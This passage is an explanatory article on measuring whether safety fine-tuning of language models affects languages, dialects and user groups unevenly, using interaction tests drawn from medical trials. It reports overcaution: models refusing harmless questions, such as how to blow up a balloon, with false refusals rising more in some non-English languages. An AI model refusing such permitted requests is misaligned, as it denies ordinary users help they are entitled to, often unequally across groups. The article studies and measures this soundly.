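# Detecting uneven effects of safety fine-tuning across languages, dialects and user groups

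## What an uneven effect is, and why many comparisons mislead

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage, including a request for help with a crime. Safety fine-tuning is further training to make the model decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Developers repeat this training as they release new versions, and an alignment update is the change it makes from one version to the next.

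A safety fine-tuning update has an uneven effect when its effect differs between groups in size or direction. For example, it might make a model refuse more harmless questions in Thai without changing its behavior in English, or protect speakers of one dialect better than speakers of another. A group is the users or prompts of one language, dialect or user population, as defined by the auditor (the person checking the update). Uneven effects are hard to detect partly because an auditor who examines enough groups will find apparent differences between them by chance, even if the update changed nothing.

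### How safety fine-tuning works

In the simplest form of safety fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a suitable refusal, and adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to produce similar refusals. The developer usually includes ordinary questions with helpful answers too, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Preference training often follows. Human raters or another model judge which of two answers to the same request is better, and the developer adjusts the model toward the one judged better.

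A small amount of safety data can make a model refuse many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Afterwards one model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. But it also apologized and declined, on safety grounds, to explain how to blow up a balloon. It properly answered only 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones.

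Surface wording is part of the cause. Most refusals in the training data open with a stock apology and then give a reason. When Kim and Kim removed the apology and trained on the reason alone, the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered rose to 71%. They then picked five words (drug, kill, money, steal, shoot) and ran the training five times, each time placing the apology only in responses to requests that contained one chosen word. The effect was clear for "shoot". The model answered 72% of harmless questions with that word when the apology had accompanied it in training, and at least 88% otherwise. The effect was less clear for "money". The answer rate fell from 60% to 42% even when the apology accompanied a different word, and to 36% when it accompanied "money" itself. With 50 test questions per word, the difference between 42% and 36% is three questions.

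*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) deleted the openly harmful words from harmful training requests and called what remained of each a refusal trigger. The harmless requests that models refused were closer to these triggers in the models' internal representations than those they answered were.

### Why groups may differ

If refusals depend partly on wording, people who word things differently may trigger refusals at different rates. Speakers of a dialect might innocently use a word that occurs in the training data mainly in threats. A translated request might lack the English words that trigger a refusal, so the model might answer it even when it is harmful. Users who say something about themselves in a prompt also add words that a model can react to.

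Developers and researchers have built most safety training around English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics venues and found that English-only safety papers outnumbered those covering other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. The review also covered 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports mentioned multilingual safety training and testing.

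Raters may also add bias. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult to a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western ways. A rater who doesn't know this usage would not flag it. If raters come from only a few places, a model will probably learn the sensitivities of those places best, but it is uncertain how much of any measured difference is due to the choice of raters.

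We can't tell from this which groups will be worse off. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then trained one copy on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. A judge model compared the two copies' answers to harmless but risky-sounding questions. It preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% of the time on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The English safety data reduced helpfulness most for English users.

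Safety training can also protect users in languages missing from the training data. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained models on safety data in 44 languages and found nearly as large an improvement in other languages. Their tests of released models show that the gap between English and other languages can go in either direction. On one test set, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers in English, but 13.7% of its answers to translated prompts were unsafe. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

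Auditors comparing refusals across languages need to record the language of the instruction separately from the language of the output, because the two can affect refusals differently. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tests both. The output language that drew the most refusals differed from model to model, which the paper attributes to uneven safety tuning. But both of the models that refused did so more often when the instruction was in the language of the source text than when it was in the target language.

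Updates with no safety purpose can also have uneven effects. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning in languages other than English typically shifted safety behavior further than the same kind of training in English, sometimes toward compliance with harmful requests and sometimes toward refusal. One very small model's shift toward refusal may only reflect damage from the training, since the model also complied with fewer harmless requests.

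### Two harms to track together

An unsafe answer is a harmful reply to a harmful request. The unsafe-answer rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. The refusal rate is the share of all requests that a model refuses, so on a test of only harmless requests it measures false refusals.

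A safety update can reduce unsafe answers while increasing false refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on their multilingual safety data, its unsafe-answer rate fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but its false-refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Preference training then lowered the two rates to 2.9% and 19.8%. An evaluation that measured only unsafe answers would show a large improvement and miss the rise in false refusals. But the same two stages lowered both rates for another model, Apertus-8B. Its unsafe-answer rate fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and its false-refusal rate fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. The false-refusal figures may be somewhat too high, because the human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts they checked were harmless.

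These figures are averages over many languages, which can hide a poor result for one group. Yong and colleagues reworked earlier results for Vicuna, an older open model. Its harmlessness score averaged 69.3 over ten languages but was 18.4 in Bengali. One group may also get most of the new protection while another gets most of the new refusals.

### Measuring the effect, and three questions about it

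For either harm, the effect of an update in group g is

d_g = (rate after the update) − (rate before the update).

A positive value means the harm became more common. The interaction between groups g and h is the difference between their effects, d_g − d_h.

Yoon and colleagues use a measure of the same form, with English as the comparison group. The developers of their main test models had not released versions without safety training, so the researchers used copies of each model with the refusal mechanism removed as a stand-in for "before". On a hard set of harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-72B refused 12% in English and its stand-in refused 1%, so the effect was +11 percentage points. In Chinese the figures were 25% and 1%, an effect of +24 points. The interaction between Chinese and English is therefore +13 points.

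A difference in rates after the update doesn't establish an interaction, which means that the update affected some groups more than others. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often models refused medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers in each. GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English, so Zulu and Swahili account for about 14 of its 16 refusals. Safety training might have caused this, or the model might have handled those languages poorly from the start. We can't tell which without refusal rates from before the training.

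Audits tend to run together three questions about these quantities:

- Did this group change? (Is d_g different from zero?)
- Did it change more than others? (Is d_g − d_h different from zero?)
- Did some groups gain while others lost? (Is the effect positive in at least one group and negative in at least one other?)

These questions can have different answers. If an update raises false refusals by five points everywhere, every group has changed, but none has changed more than another. In the Qwen2.5 example, taken at face value, Chinese changed more than English, but both got worse. Only the situation in the third question, which statisticians call a qualitative interaction, means that the developer has made things better for some people and worse for others. It also takes the most evidence to establish, because there must be two real effects in opposite directions.

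### Chance variation

Every test uses a limited number of prompts, and a different selection would have given slightly different rates. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for language models by treating the test questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For a rate r on n prompts,

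standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n).

A refusal rate of 10% on 200 prompts has a standard error of 2.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two separately measured rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If one such rate is measured before an update and another after, the change between them has a standard error of 3.0 points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured change to 1.96 above it. If auditors repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true change. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the measured change if the true change were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that a particular finding is a fluke, because that probability also depends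 on how many of the tested groups really changed.

Two features of language-model tests alter these calculations. Auditors usually give the same prompts to both versions, and a prompt that one version refuses is often one that the other refuses too. Miller therefore recommends working with the difference on each prompt. If the results before and after have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 3.0 to 2.1. Translating the same questions into many languages raises the standard error of an overall average, because results on the translations of a question tend to move together and so carry less information than results on separate questions would. For one test of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated as if every translation were a separate question.

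Some published differences look weaker when their standard errors are taken into account. Yoon and colleagues describe a "double penalty" outside English, meaning weaker protection and a greater loss of helpfulness. For Gemma-3-27B, the loss of helpfulness was far larger outside English. But the reduction in unsafe answers from safety training was only 1 to 2 points smaller in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean than in English, and each of those gaps has a standard error of more than 3 points if we treat the samples as independent. Safety training may therefore not protect this model less in those languages.

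### Eight groups

Suppose an auditor gives a model 200 harmless prompts from each of eight groups, before and after an update. The table lists the change in each group's refusal rate. For simplicity, every change has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is about right when refusal rates are near 10%.

| Group | Change in refusal rate (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
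| A | +9 | +3.1 to +14.9 | 0.003 |
| B | +5 | −0.9 to +10.9 | 0.10 |
| C | +3 | −2.9 to +8.9 | 0.32 |
| D | +2 | −3.9 to +7.9 | 0.50 |
| E | +1 | −4.9 to +6.9 | 0.74 |
| F | 0 | −5.9 to +5.9 | 1.00 |
| G | −2 | −7.9 to +3.9 | 0.50 |
| H | −6 | −11.9 to −0.1 | 0.046 |

The average change is +1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if the groups are independent, so the average alone is not good evidence that the update had any effect. Reading the rows naively, the auditor sees two p-values below 0.05 and reports that the update harmed group A, helped group H and had no effect on the other six.

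The data don't fully support any part of that report. In each of the six groups reported as unaffected, a test of this size would give a significant result only about 38% of the time if the true change were 5 points. The update may well have harmed Group B, and the auditor has no grounds for telling its members that it didn't.

The table also doesn't show that the update affected A more than B. The two changes differ by 4 points, with a standard error of 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.35, even though one change has a p-value of 0.003 and the other 0.10. Determining whether the update affected A more than B requires a test of the difference itself, which medical researchers call an interaction test.

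The claim that some groups gained while others lost depends on the result for group H, the weaker of the two findings. H's refusal rate fell by 6 percentage points on 200 prompts, which is 12 fewer refusals. If there had been only 11 fewer, the p-value would have been 0.07 and the auditor would have reported no gain for anyone.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.05, a group with no true change still has a 5% chance of a significant result. If an auditor tests eight independent groups and raises an alarm when any result is significant, the chance of a false alarm for an update that changed none of them is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%.

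Real audits are often larger. With 30 groups and five measures, such as false refusals and unsafe answers, there are 150 tests. At a 5% significance threshold, an update with no effect will produce 7.5 false alarms on average, whether or not the tests are independent. When the tests are related, as with translations of the same prompts, false alarms tend to cluster, so one audit may find none and the next may find apparent problems across a whole family of languages.

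False alarms are also equally likely to fall in either direction, so about half of the 7.5 will be apparent harms and half apparent benefits. An auditor unaware of this would see three or four of each and conclude that the update had helped some groups at the expense of others. In *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper on corrections for many tests, Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) simulated 30 groups with no effect, and the naive method flagged three.

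Comparisons mislead even more when the auditor chooses them after seeing the results. In the eight-group example, A and H are 15 points apart, and an ordinary test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.0004. But the test assumes that the auditor picked A and H in advance. Among eight groups with no true change and a standard error of 3 points each, the highest and lowest results will be about 8.5 points apart on average. The most extreme results also tend to exaggerate the true effects, because chance helped make them extreme. Shrinkage estimators are designed to reduce this error.

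The refusal figures published by Yoon and colleagues illustrate the problem. They cover seven languages besides English, three test sets and four models, with 100 prompts in each combination, which allows 84 comparisons with English. If safety training had the same effect in every language, about four of these would still be significant by chance. The largest gap is for Gemma-3-27B on the hard prompts, where the effect was 31 points greater in Vietnamese than in English. That is nearly five standard errors, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance even among 84 comparisons. The 13-point gap between Chinese and English for Qwen2.5-72B is 2.3 standard errors. It would pass the usual test if it were the only comparison, but 84 comparisons would be expected to produce a few gaps of about that size even if safety training had the same effect in every language.

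## Aspirin and star signs: how medicine tests whether a treatment harms some groups

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone audited a language model. Doctors want to know which patients a treatment helps, so researchers can divide the patients in a trial by age, sex, medical history and other traits, then look for groups that did badly. The best-known warning about this practice comes from a heart-attack trial whose investigators divided patients by star sign.

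### The ISIS-2 trial

*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports the results of the Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2), which enrolled 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks at 417 hospitals. The investigators randomly assigned patients to a month of daily aspirin or placebo tablets, and separately to an infusion of streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots) or a placebo infusion. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes (9.4%), against 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo tablets (11.8%). Aspirin reduced the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) by 23%. The standard error was 4 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

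Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, however, the odds of death were 9% higher with aspirin (standard error 13), while among those born under the other ten signs they were 28% lower (standard error 5). Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains that the investigators calculated aspirin's effect for each of the twelve signs and then combined the signs where it seemed least promising. Gemini and Libra had 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with placebo, while the other ten signs had 654 and 869. Among Capricorns, aspirin appeared to halve mortality.

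The investigators published the star-sign result because nobody would believe it. They wanted to show that when a trial is clearly positive and researchers examine many subgroups, some will appear not to benefit, even in a trial this large. SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart* reports second-hand that the journal's editors or reviewers had asked for subgroup analyses, and that Peto and his colleagues agreed but analysed star signs first.

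In the same trial, aspirin's apparent effect varied with medical history about as much as it did with star sign. Aspirin seemed not to reduce deaths among diabetics or among people who had had an earlier heart attack. The investigators believed neither result. For diabetics, another trial had found weak evidence of the opposite. Among patients with an earlier heart attack, 38 of 1,454 on aspirin had another one in hospital, against 66 of 1,483 on placebo. It would be odd for a drug to prevent heart attacks in these patients without preventing any deaths.

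Trusting a subgroup result too readily can do lasting damage. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 patients who had recently had a transient ischemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain. Only 179 were women, and a subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin would not prevent strokes in women. The US Food and Drug Administration then approved aspirin to prevent strokes in men only, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

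The ISIS-2 investigators also argued that real differences in a drug's benefit between patients are usually differences in size, not direction, as long as doctors exclude patients with a clear reason to avoid the drug. Statisticians call a difference in size alone a quantitative interaction. Auditors of language models have less reason to assume that an effect has the same direction in every group. In the experiment by Yoon, Park and Ritter, for instance, the judge model preferred the copy without extra safety training when tested in English, but on average preferred the copy with it in the four other languages.

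### Comparing two groups

Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, set out the interaction test for two groups. If the effects in the two groups are E1 and E2, with standard errors SE1 and SE2, then

z = (E1 − E2) / √(SE1² + SE2²).

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

Altman and Bland's example is a pooled analysis of hormone replacement therapy and bone fractures. In trials of younger women, the risk of fracture was 33% lower with the therapy (p = 0.03). In trials of women aged 60 and over, it was 12% lower (p = 0.22). The trials give no good evidence that the therapy works differently in the two age groups, though someone comparing the p-values would conclude that it protects only younger women. To test the difference, Altman and Bland took the logarithms of the two relative risks, −0.40 and −0.13, because the logarithms of ratios follow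 a normal distribution more closely than the ratios do. They calculated the standard errors, 0.19 and 0.11, from the widths of the published confidence intervals. The difference between the logarithms is −0.27 with a standard error of 0.22, so z is −1.24 and p is 0.2.

The formula requires independent estimates, so an auditor shouldn't use it to compare Thai with the average of all languages including Thai. If two groups receive translations of the same prompts, the auditor can again take the difference prompt by prompt.

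The difference between star signs is significant by this test. The two effects in ISIS-2 are 37 points apart, with a standard error of √(13² + 5²) = 13.9, so z is 2.7 and p is about 0.008. On the logarithmic scale, z is about 3. But the investigators picked the groups after seeing the results, which inflates z just as it did for groups A and H in the eight-group example. If a researcher divides patients into twelve equal groups that all respond identically, then compares the two with the worst results against the other ten, z will average about 2.1, which is already enough to count as significant. The ISIS-2 figure is somewhat higher, but not by enough to suggest that star signs change the effect of aspirin.

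### Comparing many groups at once

An auditor can avoid picking a pair by testing all the groups together. The usual test is Cochran's Q. It measures how far each group's effect d_g lies from the average effect d̄, in standard errors, and adds up the squares:

Q = Σ ((d_g − d̄) / SE_g)².

The average gives more weight to groups with smaller standard errors. If an update has the same true effect in all k groups, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so it averages about k − 1. For eight groups, Q then averages 7 and exceeds 14.1 only 5% of the time.

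The table applies this to the eight-group example, where the average change was +1.5 points and every standard error was 3. The last two columns are for a different test, described below.

| Group | Change in refusal rate (points) | Contribution to Q | Contribution to Q+ | Contribution to Q− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | 6.25 | 9.00 | |
| B | +5 | 1.36 | 2.78 | |
| C | +3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | |
| D | +2 | 0.03 | 0.44 | |
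| E | +1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | |
| F | 0 | 0.25 | | |
| G | −2 | 1.36 | | 0.44 |
| H | −6 | 6.25 | | 4.00 |
| Total | | 15.8 | 13.3 | 4.4 |

Q is 15.8 on 7 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the update's effects probably differ between groups. This finding is more robust than the one for group H alone. If H had 11 fewer refusals instead of 12, Q would fall only to 15.0 and p would rise to about 0.04. Groups A and H contribute most of the total, and the other six differ from each other by less than chance would typically produce. But Q tests all eight groups together, so a significant result doesn't establish which groups differ.

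Statisticians now advise against treating such a p-value as a yes-or-no answer. In *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026) interpret it as a measure of how poorly the data fit the assumption of equal effects, partly because most trials are too small to reliably detect differences in effect between subgroups.

They also deal with overlapping groups, which this form of Cochran's Q doesn't allow. Their example uses simulated data resembling a heart trial. Nineteen patient characteristics, taken singly and in pairs, give 1,408 subgroups that are large enough to test, and each patient belongs to many of them. For each subgroup, they calculate the gap between its effect and the overall effect, measured in standard errors. One of their methods estimates how large the largest gap would be by chance. It randomly keeps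 or reverses the sign of each patient's deviation from the overall effect, recalculates every subgroup's gap, and records the largest, repeating this many times. A subgroup stands out only if its gap is large compared with these largest gaps. An auditor could use the same approach when each user belongs to a language group, a country group and an age group.

### Testing for opposite effects

A qualitative interaction, in which an update helps some groups and harms others, needs a separate test because a significant Q doesn't establish one. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) describes the test Gail and Simon published in 1985 as the most widely used.

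The test starts from the assumption that all the true effects lie on the same side of zero, or at zero. The auditor squares each group's effect in standard errors and adds up the positive and negative groups separately:

Q+ = Σ (d_g / SE_g)² over groups with a positive effect,

Q− = Σ (d_g / SE_g)² over groups with a negative effect.

The test statistic measures how far the results are from the nearest pattern without opposite effects. In the eight-group example, a positive change means more refusals. Moving G and H up to zero would give a pattern in which no group gained, at a distance of 4.4. Moving A, B, C, D and E down to zero would give one in which no group was harmed, at a distance of 13.3. The statistic is the smaller distance, 4.4.

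How large it must be depends on the number of groups. The hardest case to rule out is one in which the update strongly affected a single group and had no effect on the other seven. Each of those seven still has an even chance of an apparent effect in the opposite direction. The p-value allows for this:

p = Σ (probability that h of the k − 1 unaffected groups fall on the opposite side) × (probability that a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom exceeds the statistic),

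where the sum runs from h = 1 to k − 1. Held (2024), in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, gives code for this formula, and SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* uses the same one. For eight groups, the statistic must exceed 9.3 to be significant at the 5% level. For two groups the threshold is 2.7. As *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (2024) notes, this means that both groups must be at least 1.64 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions.

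A statistic of 4.4 for eight groups gives a p-value of about 0.29, so the data do not show that the update helped some groups and harmed others. For them to show this with the other results unchanged, H's refusal rate would have had to fall by about 9 points instead of 6.

This is consistent with the significant result for Q, which is evidence that the effects are unequal, because effects can be unequal without being opposite. The update might have raised refusals substantially in A, slightly in several other groups, and not at all in G and H, whose apparent gains would then be due to chance. The data fit that account reasonably well, but they also fit one in which H really gained, so the auditor can't report that no group did.

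The same combination occurred in a real trial. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, reanalyzed IHAST, a trial in 1,001 patients that tested whether cooling the body during surgery for a burst brain aneurysm improves recovery. Among men, 69% had a good outcome with cooling and 57% without. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The p-value was 0.03 for the interaction test but above 0.2 for the Gail-Simon test. The apparent harm to women was only about 0.4 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be chance even if men and women did respond differently.

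Bayman and colleagues also calculated the probability of opposite effects with a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption about how effects vary. The probability was 16% before they included the data and 64% after. When they counted only effects of at least about 10 percentage points in each direction, it was practically zero. An auditor who decides in advance how large a change matters can also get a useful answer from an otherwise inconclusive test.

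The choice of test and scale can also change the conclusion. Gail and Simon illustrated their test with a trial of four groups of patients. On the share of patients free of disease after three years, their test gives a p-value of 0.088. A newer test gives 0.040 on the same figures, according to *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023). That newer test, set out in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017), checks separately whether all the effects could be zero or positive and whether all could be zero or negative, and reports the larger p-value. If we measure the effects as logarithms of relative hazards, which compare how quickly patients relapse, the original Gail-Simon test gives about 0.03. An auditor who chooses the test and scale after seeing the data can therefore get a p-value on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

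### The cost in sample size

Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting an overall effect. Suppose the overall effect, measured on all the data, has a standard error of s. If we split the data in half, the effect in each half has a standard error of √2 × s. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, and its standard error is √(2s² + 2s²) = 2s. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as much data.

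If the interaction is also half as large as the overall effect, the standard error must be halved again, and the study needs sixteen times as much data. To have the same chance of detecting such an interaction as ISIS-2 had of detecting aspirin's overall effect, a trial would need about 275,000 patients. If the interaction is twice as large as the overall effect, the original sample is generally enough, as *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* points out.

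Unequal group sizes increase the sample needed. When one group supplies 10% of the data, measuring how the effect differs between that group and the rest as precisely as the overall effect takes eleven times the sample. Auditors can often write more prompts for a small group, which is easier than finding more patients with a rare condition for a medical trial.

### Harm that the tests miss

A test that needs this much data will often miss real harm. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, considered a ten-hospital trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit. They proved that if the treatment is as harmful at two of the hospitals as it is beneficial on average, the Gail-Simon test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the opposite effects. If the harm occurs at only one hospital, the chance is at most 22%. The test can do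 no better than a test on the harmed patients alone, and there are too few of them for that test to detect the harm reliably.

In one of their simulations, with five groups and true effects in both directions, the ordinary interaction test was significant in 77% of trials and the Gail-Simon test in 4%. Statisticians commonly recommend running the interaction test first, and testing for opposite effects only if there is evidence of some difference. Boos and colleagues feared that researchers who did so would take a nonsignificant Gail-Simon result as proof that the differences were harmless. In an audit, the small language communities that most need protection would be most exposed to this mistake.

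In 1993, Piantadosi and Gail proposed an alternative for treatments that harm only a few groups. Their range test uses only the highest and lowest results. With eight groups, it is significant if one result is at least 2.4 standard errors above zero and another is at least 2.4 below. In the eight-group example, A is 3 above but H is only 2 below, so this test is not significant either. In the simulation just described, it detected the opposite effects in only 8% of trials.

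Boos and colleagues prefer to measure how much the effects vary. They divide the estimated standard deviation of the true effects by the average effect, ignoring its sign, and suggest that a ratio clearly above 0.5 is a concern. The ratio is 2.2 in the eight-group example. But the average effect there is so close to zero that the ratio could be very different in another sample, a weakness they acknowledge.

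When a treatment helps some groups and harms others, tests of its average effect can produce false alarms more often than intended. Luschei and Brannath (2025), in *Family-wise error rate control in clinical trials with overlapping populations*, simulated three groups with true effects of zero, +4 and −1, which averaged exactly zero when weighted by the groups' shares of the population. They tested the treatment in all three groups together and in the last two together, using standard methods meant to limit the chance of any false alarm to 2.5%. The actual chance was 18% to 19%, because random samples contained slightly too many members of some groups and too few of others. Auditors who sample real user traffic could run into the same problem, which they would avoid by fixing each group's share of the prompts to match its share of users.

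Differences in the size of an effect may also matter, even when its direction is the same in every group. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, point out that if a decision depends only on whether a treatment helps or harms, only opposite effects can make a single recommendation wrong for some groups. If the decision also depends on costs, burdens or a minimum worthwhile benefit, differences in size can change it too. An update that raises false refusals by 9 points in one group and 1 point in another harms both, but a developer might reasonably accept only the 1-point increase.

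### What makes a subgroup claim credible

Because of these difficulties, medical researchers look for more than a p-value. In *A Consumer’s Guide to Subgroup Analyses*, Oxman and Guyatt say readers should consider how large the difference is, whether it is statistically significant, whether the researchers proposed it before the analysis, whether it was one of only a few they tested, whether the comparison was made within one study or between studies, whether other studies agree, and whether indirect evidence supports it. The star-sign finding does well on size, significance and comparison within one study, but it fails because the investigators found it by searching twelve groups and had no reason to expect a difference.

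ISIS-2 also contains a subgroup claim worth taking seriously. Researchers expected clot-dissolving drugs to work better the sooner patients received them, and the trial's protocol named time since the onset of pain as its most important subsidiary analysis. Streptokinase reduced the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered within four hours and by 17% in those who entered later, each with a standard error of 6 points. The z for this difference is 2.1, smaller than the z for the star signs, but the difference is more credible because the investigators had planned the comparison in advance. When they combined six trials, including ISIS-2, the reduction was 31% for treatment within three hours and 14% for treatment after six or more, and this difference was also significant.

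In GISSI, an earlier trial of streptokinase, the drug seemed to benefit only patients who were under 65, had damage at the front of the heart, or began treatment within six hours. According to lecture slides by Fleming, ISIS-2 and two other trials did not confirm that the benefit was limited to these groups.

Current guidance largely follows from such cases. *Treating Individuals 2* recommends a few clinically important subgroup analyses, defined and justified in advance, in trials large enough to support them or in several trials combined. It advises skepticism about effects discovered later, however significant. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* describes a framework for reviewers who support the US Preventive Services Task Force, which also favors stating the expected direction of the difference. Peto, who is stricter, would give somewhat more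 weight to a single subgroup analysis if researchers specified it and its direction in advance, but he warns that a protocol listing several can still produce seriously wrong answers.

A small study gives weak evidence about subgroups even when they are named in advance. The protocol for *Efficacy and safety of Yinaokang capsules on functional recovery*, a pilot trial in stroke patients, names its subgroups beforehand but treats every subgroup result as exploratory. The researchers will show separate effects only if the interaction test gives a p-value below 0.10, and even then will describe the difference as something for later trials to check. They also state that a higher p-value won't rule out real differences. An auditor may be able to run the follow-up test with just another set of prompts, so there is seldom a good reason to skip it.

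## American, Indian and Nigerian English before and after alignment

If a developer has released the versions of a language model from before and after each stage of training, researchers can measure the effect of that training directly. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) appears to have been the first study to do so for speakers of different kinds of English. The models in the study have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the accuracy figures below do not describe current models. But few later studies have matched the design, and auditors still draw similar kinds of conclusion.

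### The experiment

The study covers nine models. Two are base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, trained only to continue text. Four are chat models that developers built from them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. Each chat model went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training. The other three are versions of Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr saved after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. Developers used this training at least as much to make the models useful as to make them safe, and the dialect test measures comprehension, not refusals.

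The test uses recordings from *MD3* (Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), in which pairs of people in the United States, India and Nigeria played a guessing game over online calls. One player had to get the other to say a secret word without using it or any of five related words. One Nigerian player got a partner to say "science fiction" by referring to the classes in secondary school. Ryan and colleagues kept the games in which the partner succeeded, cut each transcript just before the correct guess, and asked the models for the word.

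The base models did about equally badly in all three dialects. Llama 2 named the word in about 5% of games and Mistral in about 8%. Fine-tuning improved accuracy in all three dialects, but by different amounts. From Mistral to Mistral SFT, the version from which Zephyr's developers started preference training, accuracy rose by 15.2 percentage points in Indian English, 20.3 in Nigerian English and 29.3 in American English. Across the study, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before training to as much as 17.1 points after it.

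### How uncertain the growth in the gap is

Ryan and colleagues give confidence intervals for each accuracy, but not for the differences between the gains, and they don't state how many games they used. *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter* (Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein, 2024) also kept only the successful word games from these recordings, which left 414 American, 212 Indian and 257 Nigerian games. If we assume the same numbers and a starting accuracy of 8% in every dialect, we can estimate each interaction and its standard error. In the table, OpenChat is Starling before preference training.

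| Change | Comparison | Difference in gains (points) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | American − Indian | 14.1 | 4.4 | 5.5 to 22.7 | 0.001 |
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | American − Nigerian | 9.0 | 4.3 | 0.6 to 17.4 | 0.03 |
| Mistral to OpenChat | American − Indian | 16.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 to 24.9 | 0.0005 |
| Mistral to OpenChat | American − Nigerian | 8.4 | 4.4 | −0.3 to 17.1 | 0.06 |

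Accuracy on these games therefore very probably rose more in American than in Indian English. The evidence that it rose more in American than in Nigerian English is weaker, and that difference would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

The models saw the same games before and after training, which probably makes the true standard errors smaller than these. But the Indian recordings come from only 27 speakers and the American ones from 38, and this makes the true errors larger, because a clear or confusing speaker affects every game they describe. If results from the same speaker's games had a correlation of just 0.1, the American–Indian difference for Mistral SFT would fall from 3.2 standard errors to about 2.4. The speakers are also a narrow sample, since all the Indians are native speakers of Telugu and all the Nigerians are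 native speakers of Yoruba.

### The floor effect

The conclusion that training created the gap holds only if the base models handled the dialects equally well, which the data can't show. When a test is so hard that everyone scores near zero, differences in ability hardly show up in the scores, a problem statisticians call a floor effect.

Suppose a model understands 40% of the American games well enough to name the word, but only 25% of the Indian ones. The base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it answers in the required form only a fifth of the time. It then scores 8% in American English and 5% in Indian English. With this many games, the 3-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors, so a researcher would probably report no difference. Now suppose fine-tuning only teaches the model to answer in the required form 95% of the time. The scores rise to 38% and 24%. The gap has grown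 from 3 points to 14, although the model understands each dialect as well as it did before.

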